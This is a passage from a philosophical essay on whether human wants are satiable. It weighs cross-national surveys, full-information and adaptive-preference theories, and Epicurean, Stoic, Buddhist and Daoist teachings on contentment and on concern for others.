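That choice is strange if her wants are satiable in the sense of min(r, r*), because someone who gains nothing from money beyond $10 million should be indifferent between that prize and the largest. Someone who prefers the smaller prize must either think that too much money does harm, like water in the vessel that tips over when full, or want to seem modest. She is also passing up $99.99 billion that she could have given to other people. Most respondents probably took a question about their ideal life to be about their own needs, so their answers are better evidence of what they want for themselves than of everything they value.

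*Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that people who chose the maximum were more likely to say they would use the money on social problems, although most would still have spent it on themselves. They also ranked other people's welfare no higher among their values than anyone else did.

Bain and Bongiorno found that unlimited wants were more common in countries with a stronger focus on the group and more acceptance of differences in power. Many countries shaped by Confucianism fit that description, so this trend would suggest that people there choose the maximum more often, the reverse of the pattern in the first study. However, Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022) describes China as an anomaly, with few unlimited wants despite high scores on both dimensions. Reynolds reports that 8 per cent of people in China had unlimited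 wants, compared with 32 per cent in the United States. In India, most people chose $1 million or less.

China and India therefore fit the idea that these traditions moderate wants. Indonesia also fits, but at the high end, with the largest share choosing the maximum (39 per cent) and some of the highest ideals on the five scales. But only 11 per cent of Russians chose the maximum, the lowest share in the larger of Bain and Bongiorno's two rounds, and most Russians, like most Indians, chose $1 million or less. Evidently, a country doesn't need a Buddhist or Confucian past for its people to want relatively little money.

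Zitelmann (2022), in *Attitudes towards the rich in China, Japan, South Korea, and Vietnam*, reports surveys of about 1,000 people in each country on how important it was to them personally to be rich. About three-quarters of Vietnamese respondents (76 per cent) called it very or fairly important, as did 63 per cent of South Koreans, half of the Chinese and 43 per cent of the Japanese. Across the United States and six European countries, the average was only 28 per cent.

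These findings are compatible with the lottery results, because a person can want a million dollars badly and have no use for a billion. Vietnam is much poorer than Sweden, and people without savings have good reason to want some, but Japan is not poor. If centuries of teaching about contentment had made people indifferent to wealth, fewer Japanese and Koreans than Europeans should think it important to be rich. At most, the traditions seem to have lowered the amount people consider enough, while leaving many of them keen to reach it.

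### Would they stop at ten million?

Economics textbooks commonly teach that people's wants are unlimited, and some economists answered Bain and Bongiorno by pointing to Richard Easterlin's earlier work. Bain's *Is modern economics built on a lie?* describes the evidence, an American survey from 1975 to 1991 that asked people which of ten goods, such as a second car or a vacation home, they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that people wanted about two more of the goods than they had, and that this gap stayed the same as their incomes rose.

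In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalysed the data from all 11,865 respondents and found that about a third had no unfulfilled wants. People with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average. Reviewers objected that a list of ten goods can't include everything someone might want. This is an equally serious problem for the new analysis and for Easterlin's, since someone who already has all ten may want a yacht. Bain adds that only about half the respondents said they wanted a lot of money, and that a journal editor told him hardly any economists literally believe that wants are unlimited.

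People who have never had $10 million may also be wrong about whether they would stop there. *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (2019) cites a 2005 survey of wealthy people by PNC Advisors. Those with at least $5 million said they needed a median of $10.4 million, and those with at least $10 million said they needed $18.1 million. The rich are not a representative sample, because people who are easily satisfied are less likely to pursue a fortune. Still, the figures are a reason to treat the lottery answers as predictions about r*, which could rise once people had the money.

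### Inheriting a culture and practising a discipline

Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) looked again at whether people want the most happiness they can have, this time in more countries, including Buddhist Bhutan. Their paper, *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, combined two surveys with nearly 20,000 participants in 66 countries. Participants described how satisfied with life an ideal or perfect person would be. In one of the surveys, 81.5 per cent of people in Bhutan placed the ideal below "very happy", as did at least 70 per cent in Japan. But at least 70 per cent also did so in Ghana, Nigeria and Pakistan, where none of the four traditions has had much influence.

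Ideals were higher in countries with more wealth, schooling, democracy and individualism, even after the researchers allowed for how satisfied people already were. Krys and colleagues suggest that a mild climate and relatively little disease let north-western Europeans aim at happiness when others had to concentrate on survival. Even if climate is not responsible, these differences between countries might explain the moderate ideals in Japan and Bhutan without reference to Buddhism. Results for particular countries also differ between measures. In this survey, 86 per cent of Germans thought the ideal person would be at least very happy, whereas Germans in the second survey by Hornsey and colleagues averaged 72 on the five scales, about the same as the holistic nations. Some participants may have described the person they thought they ought to be rather than the one they wanted to be.

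Krys and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about individuals from national averages. Even if Buddhist countries had lower ideals on average, the practising Buddhists in them might have higher ideals than their neighbours. Many people in these countries don't practise much. *Religion and Spirituality in East Asian Societies* (Evans, Cooperman and colleagues, 2024), a Pew Research Center survey, found that the share of people who say they have no religion ranges from 27 per cent in Taiwan to 61 per cent in Hong Kong (figures from Hinduism Today, 2024). According to Religion News Service, 87 per cent of adults in Taiwan believe in karma, but only 34 per cent say they ever meditate and 11 per cent call religion very important to them. Belief is evidently much more common than the training that was supposed to change people's desires.

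Confucianism complicates the comparison further. South Korea and Singapore were classed as holistic mainly because of it, but Xunzi, a Confucian, denied that people want little, so someone raised on his teaching might learn to ask for less while still wanting just as much.

If reflection made people moderate, those with more education or more time to think might want less. Hornsey and colleagues found no relation between education and people's ideals for themselves, and older people had slightly higher ideals than younger ones. In the lottery, older people were less likely to choose $100 billion. Age may therefore weaken the wish for money without weakening the wish for health or happiness. But neither education nor aging is much like the discipline that Epictetus or the Buddha taught.

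Hornsey and colleagues asked their respondents to think carefully and not answer automatically. A woman in Osaka who writes that she would like to live to 100, even with eternal youth, may have considered a second century and decided it would add nothing to her life. Or she may have written the number a modest person is supposed to give, and would still want to live longer when she was 99.

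## Is the change a discovery about one's wants or a replacement of them?

Suppose a merchant enters a monastery wanting a third warehouse and leaves ten years later wanting only a bowl of rice and a dry place to sleep. He may have discovered what he wanted all along, or the monastery may have replaced his wants with others. A head injury can also make someone contented, but his contentment wouldn't be evidence of what people want on reflection. The four traditions are evidence about such idealized preferences only if their disciplines change people more in the way learning does than in the way an injury does.

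### What a fully informed person would want

Many philosophers think that what is good for someone depends on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, builds up this full-information account in steps. The simplest view is that a thing is good for a person if she desires it. This fails when she desires a strong drug without knowing its later effects on her, so philosophers ask instead what she would desire if she knew them. She would also have to know her alternatives, understand what she had learned and choose sensible means to her ends. And since she can't learn exactly how a film will affect her from a description, she would have to experience every life open to her.

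Someone who had done all this might be a poor guide for the person she used to be. Shemmer's example is an uneducated labourer whose informed self has come to love proving theorems and wants a hard mathematical problem, which has little to do with a good life for the labourer. To solve this, Peter Railton proposed in the 1980s asking what the informed self would want the actual self to want.

The change affects how much counts as enough. Shemmer imagines an informed self who has tasted many wines and wants expensive ones, but sees that his actual self would enjoy them too little to justify the price. On Railton's version, cheap wine is therefore good enough for the actual self. But someone who had really tasted all those wines would have the trained palate and want the expensive bottle. Full experience could lower r*, but it could also raise it, as the Daoists feared when they warned against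 connoisseurship.

Shemmer also considers an informed self who converts to a religion that the evidence permits but does not require. He argues that this self should recommend conversion only if he could justify it, at least in principle, to someone the actual self has reason to trust. The same condition would apply to a Stoic whose calm depends on belief in providence or a monk whose effort depends on belief in rebirth.

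### Brandt's therapy for desires

Richard Brandt came closest to the four traditions, because in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) he described a procedure for criticizing desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly brings relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moment. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment and irrational if it would not.

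Brandt was concerned with things people want for their own sake. If the woman with the small, sound house wanted a mansion only as an investment, looking at house prices might settle the matter. If she wanted it for its own sake, Brandt would have her picture the debts, the cleaning and how she would probably feel after a year, each time the wish came back. He would call the wish irrational if it died away, and rational if it was as strong as ever after the hundredth repetition, even if it would ruin her.

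Brandt described four common sources of irrational desire: false beliefs, artificial influences during upbringing, generalizing from untypical examples, and early deprivation, which can leave people with an exaggerated desire for what they lacked. Epicurus also blamed false beliefs for empty desires, and the Daoists who complained about displaying precious goods were objecting to an artificial influence. Neither Epicurus nor the Daoists said much about deprivation, although it might explain why some people who grew up poor can't stop saving.

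The ancient disciplines fit Brandt's procedure less well than they fit his list. He allowed only reflection on available information, and excluded the prestige of a teacher, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. Epicurus's question about what will happen if a desire is satisfied easily meets this standard. Seneca's days of hard bread come close, since they give Lucilius information he could hardly get from a book. But Seneca reports that Epicureans told one another to act as if Epicurus were watching, which relies on a teacher's prestige, and Epictetus scolded his students. A Buddhist monk reveres his teacher, lives under rules that carry penalties, and may find concentration blissful, so three of Brandt's exclusions apply to him.

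If such a monk stops wanting good food, information alone might have been enough to change the desire, or his other training might have caused the whole change. Sennett criticizes Brandt for isolating the cognitive elements of therapies that also use others, and for neglecting cases in which several causes help to change a desire. To apply Brandt's criterion to the monk, someone would have to find out what he would want if he had learned the same facts without the robes, the rules and the bliss.

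Brandt accepted that some desires learned early in life would resist any treatment, and he counted these as rational. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater who fully understands the danger would then have a rational desire to go on eating. He proposes calling a desire irrational if exposure to the facts weakens it, rational if exposure creates or strengthens it, and neither if exposure has no effect. On either scheme, the traditions' claim that unlimited wants rest on mistakes is a prediction about how particular people would respond to the treatment, and it could be true of the woman and false of King Koravya. If the king still wanted the next country after the treatment, Brandt would have to call his desire rational, while Sennett could say only that it was not irrational.

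### Vivid facts that correct nothing

A desire can also disappear without having been a mistake. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard considers someone who vividly imagines the other diners digesting their food and no longer wants to eat in company. What he imagines is true, but he was not wrong to enjoy dinner with friends. Gibbard also considers an honest official who would start taking bribes if he pictured clearly enough what the money could buy, so imagining something vividly can increase desire as well as reduce it.

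The first example is uncomfortably close to some ancient exercises. Buddhist manuals include a meditation on the repulsiveness of food. The Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius reminded himself that fine wine was grape juice and that his purple robe was sheep's wool dyed with the blood of shellfish. His description was accurate, but so would be a description of how the wine tasted. Velleman (1988) argued more generally, in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, that people can represent the same facts in different ways and may be moved differently by each. Brandt therefore needs a reason to call one of these representations ideally vivid.

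A fair exposure to the facts about the mansion would include both the debts and the pleasure of thirty years of morning light. The Buddha told his monks to understand the attraction of sensual pleasures as well as their drawbacks, but a monk who spends years contemplating the drawbacks has not given the attraction equal attention.

*Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes the broader criticism that Brandt confuses conditioning with rational deliberation. On this view, he can at most distinguish psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones. That might be enough if philosophy is like medicine, as Epicurus suggested. But a contented person could be healthier than an ambitious one without understanding anything better.

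David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that anyone could be fully informed in the required sense. Sobel (1994) concludes in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable. As Shemmer summarizes their argument, a fully informed person would have to experience events from conflicting points of view and compare them, but having one point of view excludes having the other. For example, someone judging between the merchant's life and the monk's would have to feel what it is like both to be ambitious and to have no ambition.

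Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, describes such a judge as so "chameleon-like" that she would have no personality on which to base a preference for either life. He doesn't think Rosati has proved that this judge is impossible, and he points out that Rosati's arguments do not apply to a more modest account, which requires only the knowledge people are capable of having. Any tradition could offer the merchant at most that much knowledge.

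Rosati's other objection is that people may not care what their informed selves want. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that people are already motivated partly by their ideals about what kind of person to be. If so, a merchant who wishes he were less greedy has a reason of his own to listen to his contented self, but one who admires greed does not.

### Sour grapes

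Isaiah Berlin made a harsher charge in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He said Stoics and Buddhist sages free themselves from frustration by giving up whatever they cannot be sure of getting. He called this a sublime form of sour grapes and compared it to escaping the pain of a wounded leg by cutting off the leg.

In the fable, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) uses the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people unintentionally lower to fit what is available. Since the fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't have them, his not wanting them can't justify keeping them from him. Yet if justice consists in satisfying people's wants, keeping them from him does him no wrong.

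Elster contrasted this with character planning, in which people know their options are limited and deliberately shape their wants to fit. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) reports that Elster thought people who adapt tend to give up more than they must, whereas planners can match their wants exactly to what is possible. Adaptive people usually disparage what they can't get, while planners learn to value what they can get. In a preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's book, Richard Holton writes that "the fox is no Buddhist" and counts Stoic and Buddhist strategies as rational planning.

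Elster's chapter on the fable, *Sour grapes* (2016), opens with a remark by the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm. He says the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if it did not depend on an illusion about the grapes, since a Buddhist should expose the illusion in the desire. A monk can admit that the grapes are sweet and still say that eating them will not satisfy him for long. This defence works less well for Marcus Aurelius, because he disparaged the wine itself.

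Colburn thinks Elster never quite explained why adaptation is bad and planning is not. Adaptation can't be bad merely because it is unconscious, since people don't consciously decide to become hungry or sleepy either. He proposes that an influence undermines a person's independence when it works only if she is unaware of it. In one of his examples, cinema-goers want ice cream because the management has flashed single-frame advertisements during the film, but they think they want it for its taste. The fox likewise can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realizes that he believes it only because they are out of reach.

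By this test, much Stoic and Buddhist practice is acceptable because the student knows its purpose. Epictetus, for example, openly tells beginners to give up desire for now. Yet Colburn concedes that someone might knowingly submit to an expert in covert techniques. A novice could enter a monastery knowing its purpose and still change in ways he would resist if he noticed them.

Deliberate adjustment can itself be troubling. Colburn mentions David Zimmerman's worry about people who consciously eliminate their desires because their options are drastically limited. Epictetus had been a slave, and a slave who trains himself not to want freedom is both planning his character and coping with an injustice. Elster came to think he had been too enthusiastic about planning. In his preface he says there is "hubris" in the view that people can master their souls, because they cannot reach some states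 by aiming at them.

### Contented deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen objected to measuring how well people live by how satisfied they are, because the very poor often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible. For example, he cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were among the most neglected people in that society.

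*Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* (Nussbaum, 2012) opens with a passage in which a woman recalls a doctor's anger at the filthy women's quarters. He had assumed that the women suffered constantly, but she says that people with low self-regard do not find neglect unjust, "and so it does not cause them pain". Nussbaum also describes poor village women who were not angry about dirty water until a programme taught them what they could demand. They then petitioned the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Some philosophers reply that the women would always have preferred clean water but had not known they could get it. On their reading, information revealed an existing preference and made the women harder to satisfy.

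Epicurus could agree with Sen about the widows, since health is necessary, an untreated illness hurts, and a woman who has stopped complaining still needs a doctor. Sen's argument is a bigger problem for the Stoics. They would advise her to seek treatment, since health is a preferred indifferent, but they would deny that her illness made her any less happy. If neglect rather than philosophy had led her to the same opinion, a Stoic could object to how she came to hold it but not to the opinion itself.

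In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people might engineer themselves, or their offspring, to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances. The children are a hard case for Colburn's test because they could learn exactly what their parents had done and still approve of it, so nothing would have to be hidden from them. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't treat dissatisfaction as a reliable guide either, since people who get what they hoped for soon reset their expectations and decide that more is missing. Contentment is therefore weak evidence of how good people's circumstances are, unless one also knows how they came to feel that way.

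In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Voorhoeve describes another loss. A person who ranked possible preferences only by how easily she could satisfy them would have no real commitments, because she would drop a friend or a cause as soon as an easier one came along. This description doesn't fit Buddhist monks and Stoics, who aim at demanding ideals. It fits Epicurus better, since he recommended natural desires partly because their objects are easy to get, but he also said a wise man would sometimes die for a friend.

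### The verdict before and the verdict after

Voorhoeve imagines a struggling artist who could go to business school, lose his love of art and become a successful banker. Voorhoeve scores each outcome by the person's own preferences, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The artist gives the banker's life 0.3, but would give it 1 once he became a banker. The merchant might likewise rate a monk's life at 0.3 before entering the monastery and, ten years later, at 1.

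If we count only the earlier score, we ignore what the man thinks of the life he is actually living. Using only the later one leaves out his present interest in what he becomes, and would favour any change, however strange, that left him pleased with the result. Voorhoeve finds both options unsatisfactory and suggests judging welfare by a list of goods that people with different outlooks can recognize. That may be the best way for a state to compare its citizens, but it doesn't show which preferences are the merchant's idealized ones.

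L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences both teach people what they could not have learned otherwise and change what they care about. Having a first child may be one. Her fanciful example is becoming a vampire. All the vampires recommend it, but becoming vampires changed what they care about, and a human being can't know beforehand what it would be like. Paul thinks such choices can still be rational if people base them on whether they want to discover who they would become. Ending craving completely would be an experience of this kind, so the arahants' praise of it has the same weakness as the vampires' recommendation. Four days of hard bread would not be transformative, since Lucilius can try them, return to his usual meals and compare the two.

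The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is drawn to the idea that people's values are what they would endorse under ideal conditions, but he doubts that those conditions are definite enough to determine those values. He imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, free of falsehoods and bad logic, would turn him into an egoist. The altruist may regard the book as brainwashing before he reads it, but afterwards he would say it had shown him a better way to live. Carlsmith points out that a process can easily win the approval of the people it produces, and that someone who read the same books in a different order might end up with different values. He concludes that people partly have to choose which of their possible selves to trust.

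If Carlsmith is right, the merchant's change may be neither a discovery nor a replacement, because the merchant had no settled answer beforehand. But Carlsmith also thinks a person's possible informed selves might agree about some things even if they disagree about many. Contentment that people reached by many different routes, and kept when they could easily have abandoned it, would be better evidence of such agreement than contentment that depended on one teacher.

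### Four tests

One test is to offer people abundance. The fox who called the grapes sour would presumably eat them if someone lowered the vine. A person who stays contented while plenty is within reach is probably not just adjusting to scarcity. Refusing the offer doesn't prove that someone has discovered what they want, since a man who once fell ill after oysters may refuse free ones for life. Someone who accepts may still be content, because people can enjoy having more without needing it. The most informative test would be to give someone a fortune for a year, take it away and see whether they missed it.

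The beliefs that the contentment depends on also matter. Carlsmith considers the idea that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. Epicureans taught that the gods ignore human affairs, Stoics that providence governs everything, and Buddhists that people are reborn until they end craving. These doctrines can't all be true, and they are harder to check than the traditions' more ordinary claims. If pupils of all three schools became equally contented, some of them did so with the help of false beliefs, or else the differences between the doctrines hardly mattered.

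| Tradition | A claim that experience could check | A claim that it could hardly check |
|---|---|---|
| Epicurean | A hungry person enjoys plain food as much as costly food | Pleasure cannot increase once pain has gone |
| Stoic | People can bear the poverty they fear | Only virtue is good |
| Buddhist | Getting what one craves satisfies only briefly | Craving leads to rebirth |
| Daoist | People who never see luxuries do not want them | The wants of uncivilized people are the right ones to live by |

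A third test is to ask people who have lived both ways which they prefer. John Stuart Mill said that the better of two pleasures is the one that nearly everyone who knows both prefers. But people who change may lose the ability to enjoy their old way of life. According to Diogenes Laertius, when someone asked the sceptic Arcesilaus why pupils left other schools for Epicurus's but never left the Epicureans, he joked that men can become eunuchs, but eunuchs never become men. The best judges would therefore be people who can still enjoy what they have given up.

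Researchers must also count the people who abandon a discipline. If ninety of a hundred beginners quit, the remaining ten may all agree that it taught them the truth, because everyone who thought otherwise has left.

### How the traditions fare

Epicureans are the most likely to handle the offer of abundance well. Epicurus says in the Letter to Menoeceus that people should value self-sufficiency so that they can be content with little when they have to be, not so that they always live on little. He adds that those who need luxury least enjoy it most. An Epicurean should therefore enjoy the year of wealth and give it up calmly. If the checkable claims are true and the others are not, reflective people would still need little for bodily comfort, but they could reasonably want more music or more years. The joke about eunuchs rests on the false premise that no one left the Epicureans. Timocrates,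 the brother of Epicurus's friend Metrodorus, did leave, and then accused Epicurus of eating so much that he vomited twice a day. This was probably malicious gossip, but it shows that not everyone who knew the school's life admired it.

Stoics accept wealth readily, so their real test comes when they lose it. Seneca experienced both wealth and loss. During his exile on Corsica, long before he served Nero, he assured his mother that he was not unhappy. In another work from the same years, he flattered a powerful secretary of the emperor Claudius, apparently hoping for permission to come home. A Stoic may prefer Rome to Corsica, but the flattery suggests that Seneca's desire to return was stronger than a preference. Dionysius of Heraclea, a pupil of the school's founder, Zeno, famously abandoned Stoicism altogether. He developed such a painful disease that he could no longer call pain indifferent,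 and he joined the hedonists. Stoics could say that he had never fully accepted the doctrine, but he had studied it under Zeno himself and gave it up when experience seemed to contradict it.

Buddhist texts contain some of the clearest refusals of abundance. Raṭṭhapāla turned down his father's gold, and he had grown up rich, so he was not belittling something he couldn't have. But monks preserved his story, as they did the testimony of Sunakkhatta, who left the order and complained that the Buddha had no superhuman powers, while admitting that his teaching ended the suffering of those who practised it. This admission from a critic would be valuable evidence if someone outside the order had recorded it. In Thailand, many men become monks for a few weeks or months and then return to ordinary life. They have tried both ways of living, but most planned from the start to go home, and they saw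 little of the long training. The monastics who said they would keep the medicine are a warning that learning the doctrine is not enough.

The Daoist villagers would not reach the first test, because their ruler ensures that nobody offers them anything else. They differ from the fox, who wanted the grapes before he called them sour, and from people who plan their own characters, since the ruler did the planning. Xu You would be better evidence because he knew what he was turning down, but he is a character in a story.

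## Do the teachings limit concern for other people as well?

Xu You had no use for an empire, but someone who wants little for himself may still want a great deal for others, perhaps without limit. The national surveys contained some signs of this difference but were too rough to confirm it. The ancient writers addressed the question more explicitly, and they disagreed about whether concern for others should have a limit.

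### Epicurean friends and a wall for strangers

In Doctrine 27, Epicurus says that friendship is by far the greatest thing wisdom provides for a happy life. Many of his reasons concern what a person gains from having friends. In the *Vatican Sayings*, he says that people benefit less from their friends' help than from being confident that it would come. But he also says there that friendship is worth choosing for its own sake, although it begins because it is useful, and that people must take risks for it.

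His followers disagreed about how far this went. In the first book of *De Finibus*, Torquatus reports three opinions. Some Epicureans said that nobody can keep the pleasures of friendship without loving friends as much as himself. A second group thought that people make friends for advantage and then grow fond of them, and a third that friends make a kind of pact to love each other equally. In all three versions a friend's needs count for as much as one's own, but nobody has very many friends. Even a man with a dozen friends, each needing bread, a roof and someone to talk to, would still want little for them in total.

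Epicurus expected contented people to be generous. In Saying 44 he says that a wise man who has got used to bare necessities is better at giving than at taking, and in Saying 67 that if such a man came into great wealth, he could share it out and win his neighbours' goodwill. But Epicurus also told his followers to free themselves from the prison of public affairs, and anyone who wants all of Greece to be well fed would find that hard to do.

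Saying 52 sounds more expansive. It describes friendship dancing around the inhabited world and calling on everyone to wake up to happiness (Greek text in Don, 2023, *Practical Tips On Cultivation of Friendship in the Modern World*, a post on an Epicurean forum). But Epicurus may mean only that people anywhere can make friends.

Diogenes of Oenoanda, a rich Epicurean from a small hill city in what is now south-western Turkey, went much further. In the first half of the second century AD, when he was old and expected to die soon, he paid stonecutters to carve Epicurean philosophy on a wall in the city centre. Smith (2026), in *Urbi et Orbi*, estimates that the inscription covered about 260 square metres and contained at least 25,000 words. Perhaps 70 per cent of it is missing.

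Diogenes says he used an inscription to reach a crowd because most people suffer from false beliefs, which they catch from one another like sheep in a plague. If only five or six people had been in trouble, he would have spoken to each in person. He also wanted to help people not yet born, "for they are our concern", and visitors from abroad. He denies that the visitors are really foreigners, because the whole earth is one country. He says he takes no part in politics, but speaks through the inscription as if he were taking action.

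An Epicurean believes that death is nothing to him, so he has no obvious reason to care about readers who will live after him. Diogenes supplies one possible reason in another part of the inscription, where he argues that some causes of pleasure come later than the pleasure itself. People enjoy the thought of being remembered well, although the remembering happens after they die. He could likewise have enjoyed the thought of being useful to readers he would never meet. This makes his concern consistent with hedonism, but an Epicurean who took no pleasure in that thought would have had no reason to commission an inscription. Diogenes himself gives a less hedonistic reason. He says that a good man has a responsibility to help such people, and that love of humanity moves him to do it.

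He sets some limits, and twice says that he wants to help people "of a suitable make-up", though elsewhere he promises that the inscription will be useful to everybody, young, middle-aged or old. In a damaged passage he admits that not everyone can become wise, then imagines a world in which everyone could. It would be full of justice and mutual love, and nobody would need fortifications or laws. People would do their own ploughing and digging, apparently without slaves (the word "slaves" is Smith's restoration), and would interrupt their shared study of philosophy only for as long as the farm work took.

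Diogenes wants each person to have only an Epicurean life, with modest food and good company, but he sets no limit on how many people should have it and includes all future generations. Helping more people did not require more resources, though, because his wall cost the same however many people read it.

### How the Stoics got from parents to humanity

The Stoics tried to show that concern for everyone is natural. In Cicero's dialogue, Cato starts from parents' love for their children. He argues that it would be inconsistent for nature to intend people to have children but not to make them love those children. He thinks this love develops into a wider attraction between people, so that they should feel akin to one another merely because they are human.

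The argument is weakest where it moves from concern for one's own children to concern for everyone else's. Cato compares great protectors of humanity, such as Hercules, to bulls that fight lions to defend their calves, but those calves are the bulls' own. Cato also argues that the universe is a city shared by gods and human beings, and that good citizens put the common advantage before their own. That would extend concern to strangers, but only for someone who already believes that the universe is such a city.

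Cato considers it wicked to say that one doesn't care if the world burns after one's death, and infers that people should consider the interests of posterity for its own sake. He cites dying parents who make wills and appoint guardians as evidence that people already do. His concern extends as far into the future as Diogenes's, but doesn't rely on the pleasure of being remembered.

Hierocles, a Stoic of the second century AD, treated wider concern as something to practise. In *How Should One Behave toward One's Relatives?*, translated in *Hierocles the Stoic* (2024), he places each person at the centre of ten circles. The smallest contains the person's own body. The next holds parents, siblings, wife and children, and the third holds uncles, aunts, grandparents, nephews, nieces and cousins. Then come other relatives, members of the local district, members of the tribe, fellow citizens, people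 from neighbouring cities, people of the same ethnicity and, in the largest, the human race.

The exercise is to keep pulling people inwards. Hierocles advises treating cousins more like siblings and distant relatives more like cousins. He even recommends calling cousins "brothers" and aunts "mothers", partly because he thinks the words will strengthen the feeling. For dealing with anyone at all, he suggests imagining that each person is the other. A master will treat a slave well if he considers how he would want the slave to behave if their positions were reversed. (Hierocles does not go on to ask whether the master should own him.)

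Hierocles accepts that goodwill weakens with distance in blood, and he aims to reduce the difference, not abolish it. But this partiality does not limit concern. He gives no numbers, but if goodwill halves from each circle to the next, a stranger in the outermost circle counts 1/512 as much as oneself. If 200 million people were alive at the time, nearly all of them in that circle, together they would count as much as about 390,000 people at the centre. Moving everyone in by one circle would double that figure.

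Stoic concern does not extend beyond human beings. Cato cites Chrysippus's view that other animals exist for the sake of human beings and gods, so people can use them without injustice. Cato also defends private property by comparing the world to a theatre, which is public although each seat belongs to whoever has taken it. This comparison would justify keeping one seat, but it gives less support to taking many seats while other people have to stand.

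### Why a Stoic would bring anyone bread

If food makes no difference to happiness, a Stoic who takes bread to a hungry neighbour has not made her any happier. According to the theory, only wisdom could do that, and Cato says that people are especially eager to pass on what they know. One might therefore expect a Stoic to teach her instead of bringing food.

The Stoics reply that he has the same reason to bring her breakfast as to eat his own. Food suits her nature as it suits his, so it is worth selecting for her, and virtue consists largely in selecting such things well. Because some of these advantages are greater than others, a Stoic also has a reason to go to the hungriest house first. In *On Mercy*, Seneca says that the wise man will give a hand to the shipwrecked, shelter to the exile and a coin to the poor, but without feeling pity, because pity is a form of distress. Epictetus tells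 his students to sympathize with a grieving man and even to groan with him if necessary, as long as they don't groan inwardly.

This reply explains the behaviour, but it may seem to treat the neighbour's hunger as a chance for someone else to exercise virtue. Cato denies that Stoics value other people in this way, and says that neither justice nor friendship could exist unless people wanted them for their own sake. A Stoic can also say that he chose the bread because she needs it, not because giving it would make him look good. The theory is strangest when he fails. If the bridge is down and she starves, he must say that nothing bad in the strict sense has happened to her, because only vice is bad. Most people who care about a neighbour would think that something terrible had happened, and that preventing it was the reason for trying to get across.

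Cato thinks people naturally want to benefit as many others as they can. If so, there is no limit to how many people a Stoic would want to help. But each person may need quite little, if Epictetus was right that the body's needs determine how much property a person should have. A Stoic's happiness also doesn't depend on whether his help succeeds, so he could work all his life to feed a province and still be perfectly happy if the harvest failed.

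### The vow to save every being

Early Buddhists taught goodwill, compassion, gladness at other people's good fortune, and equanimity. They called these four attitudes immeasurable because the meditator extends them in every direction to all beings, including animals.

Buddhaghosa, who wrote the standard Theravada manual of meditation in the fifth century AD, explains how to develop goodwill. The monk starts with himself, then thinks of someone he respects, a close friend, a person he has no feelings about and finally an enemy. To test whether he has succeeded, he imagines sitting with a friend, a neutral person and an enemy when bandits arrive and demand one of the four to kill. He has succeeded only if he sees no one he could give them, not even the enemy or himself.

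This exercise takes no resources, since a monk can wish every being well from his hut. Mahayana Buddhists undertook to act on the wish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Śāntideva*, a bodhisattva intends to become a Buddha and then stay within the cycle of rebirth until all sentient beings have been saved from suffering. East Asian Buddhists still recite a vow to save numberless beings. An arahant can finish his own task, but if the number of beings is infinite, a bodhisattva will have just as many left to help no matter how many he has helped.

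The best-known expression of this ambition is the *Bodhicaryāvatāra*, or guide to the bodhisattva's way of life, a long poem by Śāntideva, an Indian monk of the late seventh and early eighth centuries. In the third chapter (verses 17–21), he wishes to be a guard for people without protection, a guide for travellers, a boat or a bridge for anyone who needs to cross, a lamp, a bed and a servant, and to support all beings throughout space until they are free. In the tenth chapter (verse 55), he asks to remain for as long as space and the world last, "destroying the sufferings of the world".

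He evidently wants very little for himself. As with Song Xing, this seems to have let him attend more to what other people want.

### Suffering without an owner

Śāntideva's most famous argument for this concern is in chapter 8, verses 90–103. He first points out that other people want happiness and fear suffering as much as he does, and asks what makes him so special that he should protect only himself. In verse 97 he answers the obvious objection, that other people's pain doesn't hurt him, by replying that the pain of his future body doesn't hurt him now either, yet he takes precautions against it. He adds that it is a fantasy to think the future person will be "me", because one being dies and another is born.

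An opponent might say that each person should deal with his own pain. Śāntideva answers that the hand protects the foot, although the foot's pain is not the hand's. Then he argues from the unreality of the self:

1. A series or a collection, such as an army, is not a real thing in addition to its members.
2. A person is a series of moments and a collection of parts, so there is no real owner to whom suffering belongs.
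3. If no suffering has an owner, nobody can distinguish one suffering from another by saying "this one is mine".
4. Everyone agrees that suffering should be relieved. If any of it should be, then all of it should be.

On this argument, losing self-concern enlarges concern for others because a man's belief in a self was his only reason for putting his own toothache first. Once he gives up the belief, his toothache still hurts and needs treatment, but so does everyone else's. If each pain counts equally however many others there are, relieving a thousand similar pains is worth a thousand times as much as relieving one. Śāntideva does not say this, but it would make his concern linear, like the view that each flourishing town adds the same value.

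The argument has a gap at the fourth step. If a man's only reason for treating the toothache was that it was his, he may have no reason to treat it if there is no self. Śāntideva says that nobody disputes that suffering should be relieved. That is true of most people, but perhaps they accept only that they should relieve their own. His argument requires that pain be obviously bad no matter whose it is. This is plausible for severe pain, since people who hear a stranger screaming usually think the pain should stop without needing to know whose it is.

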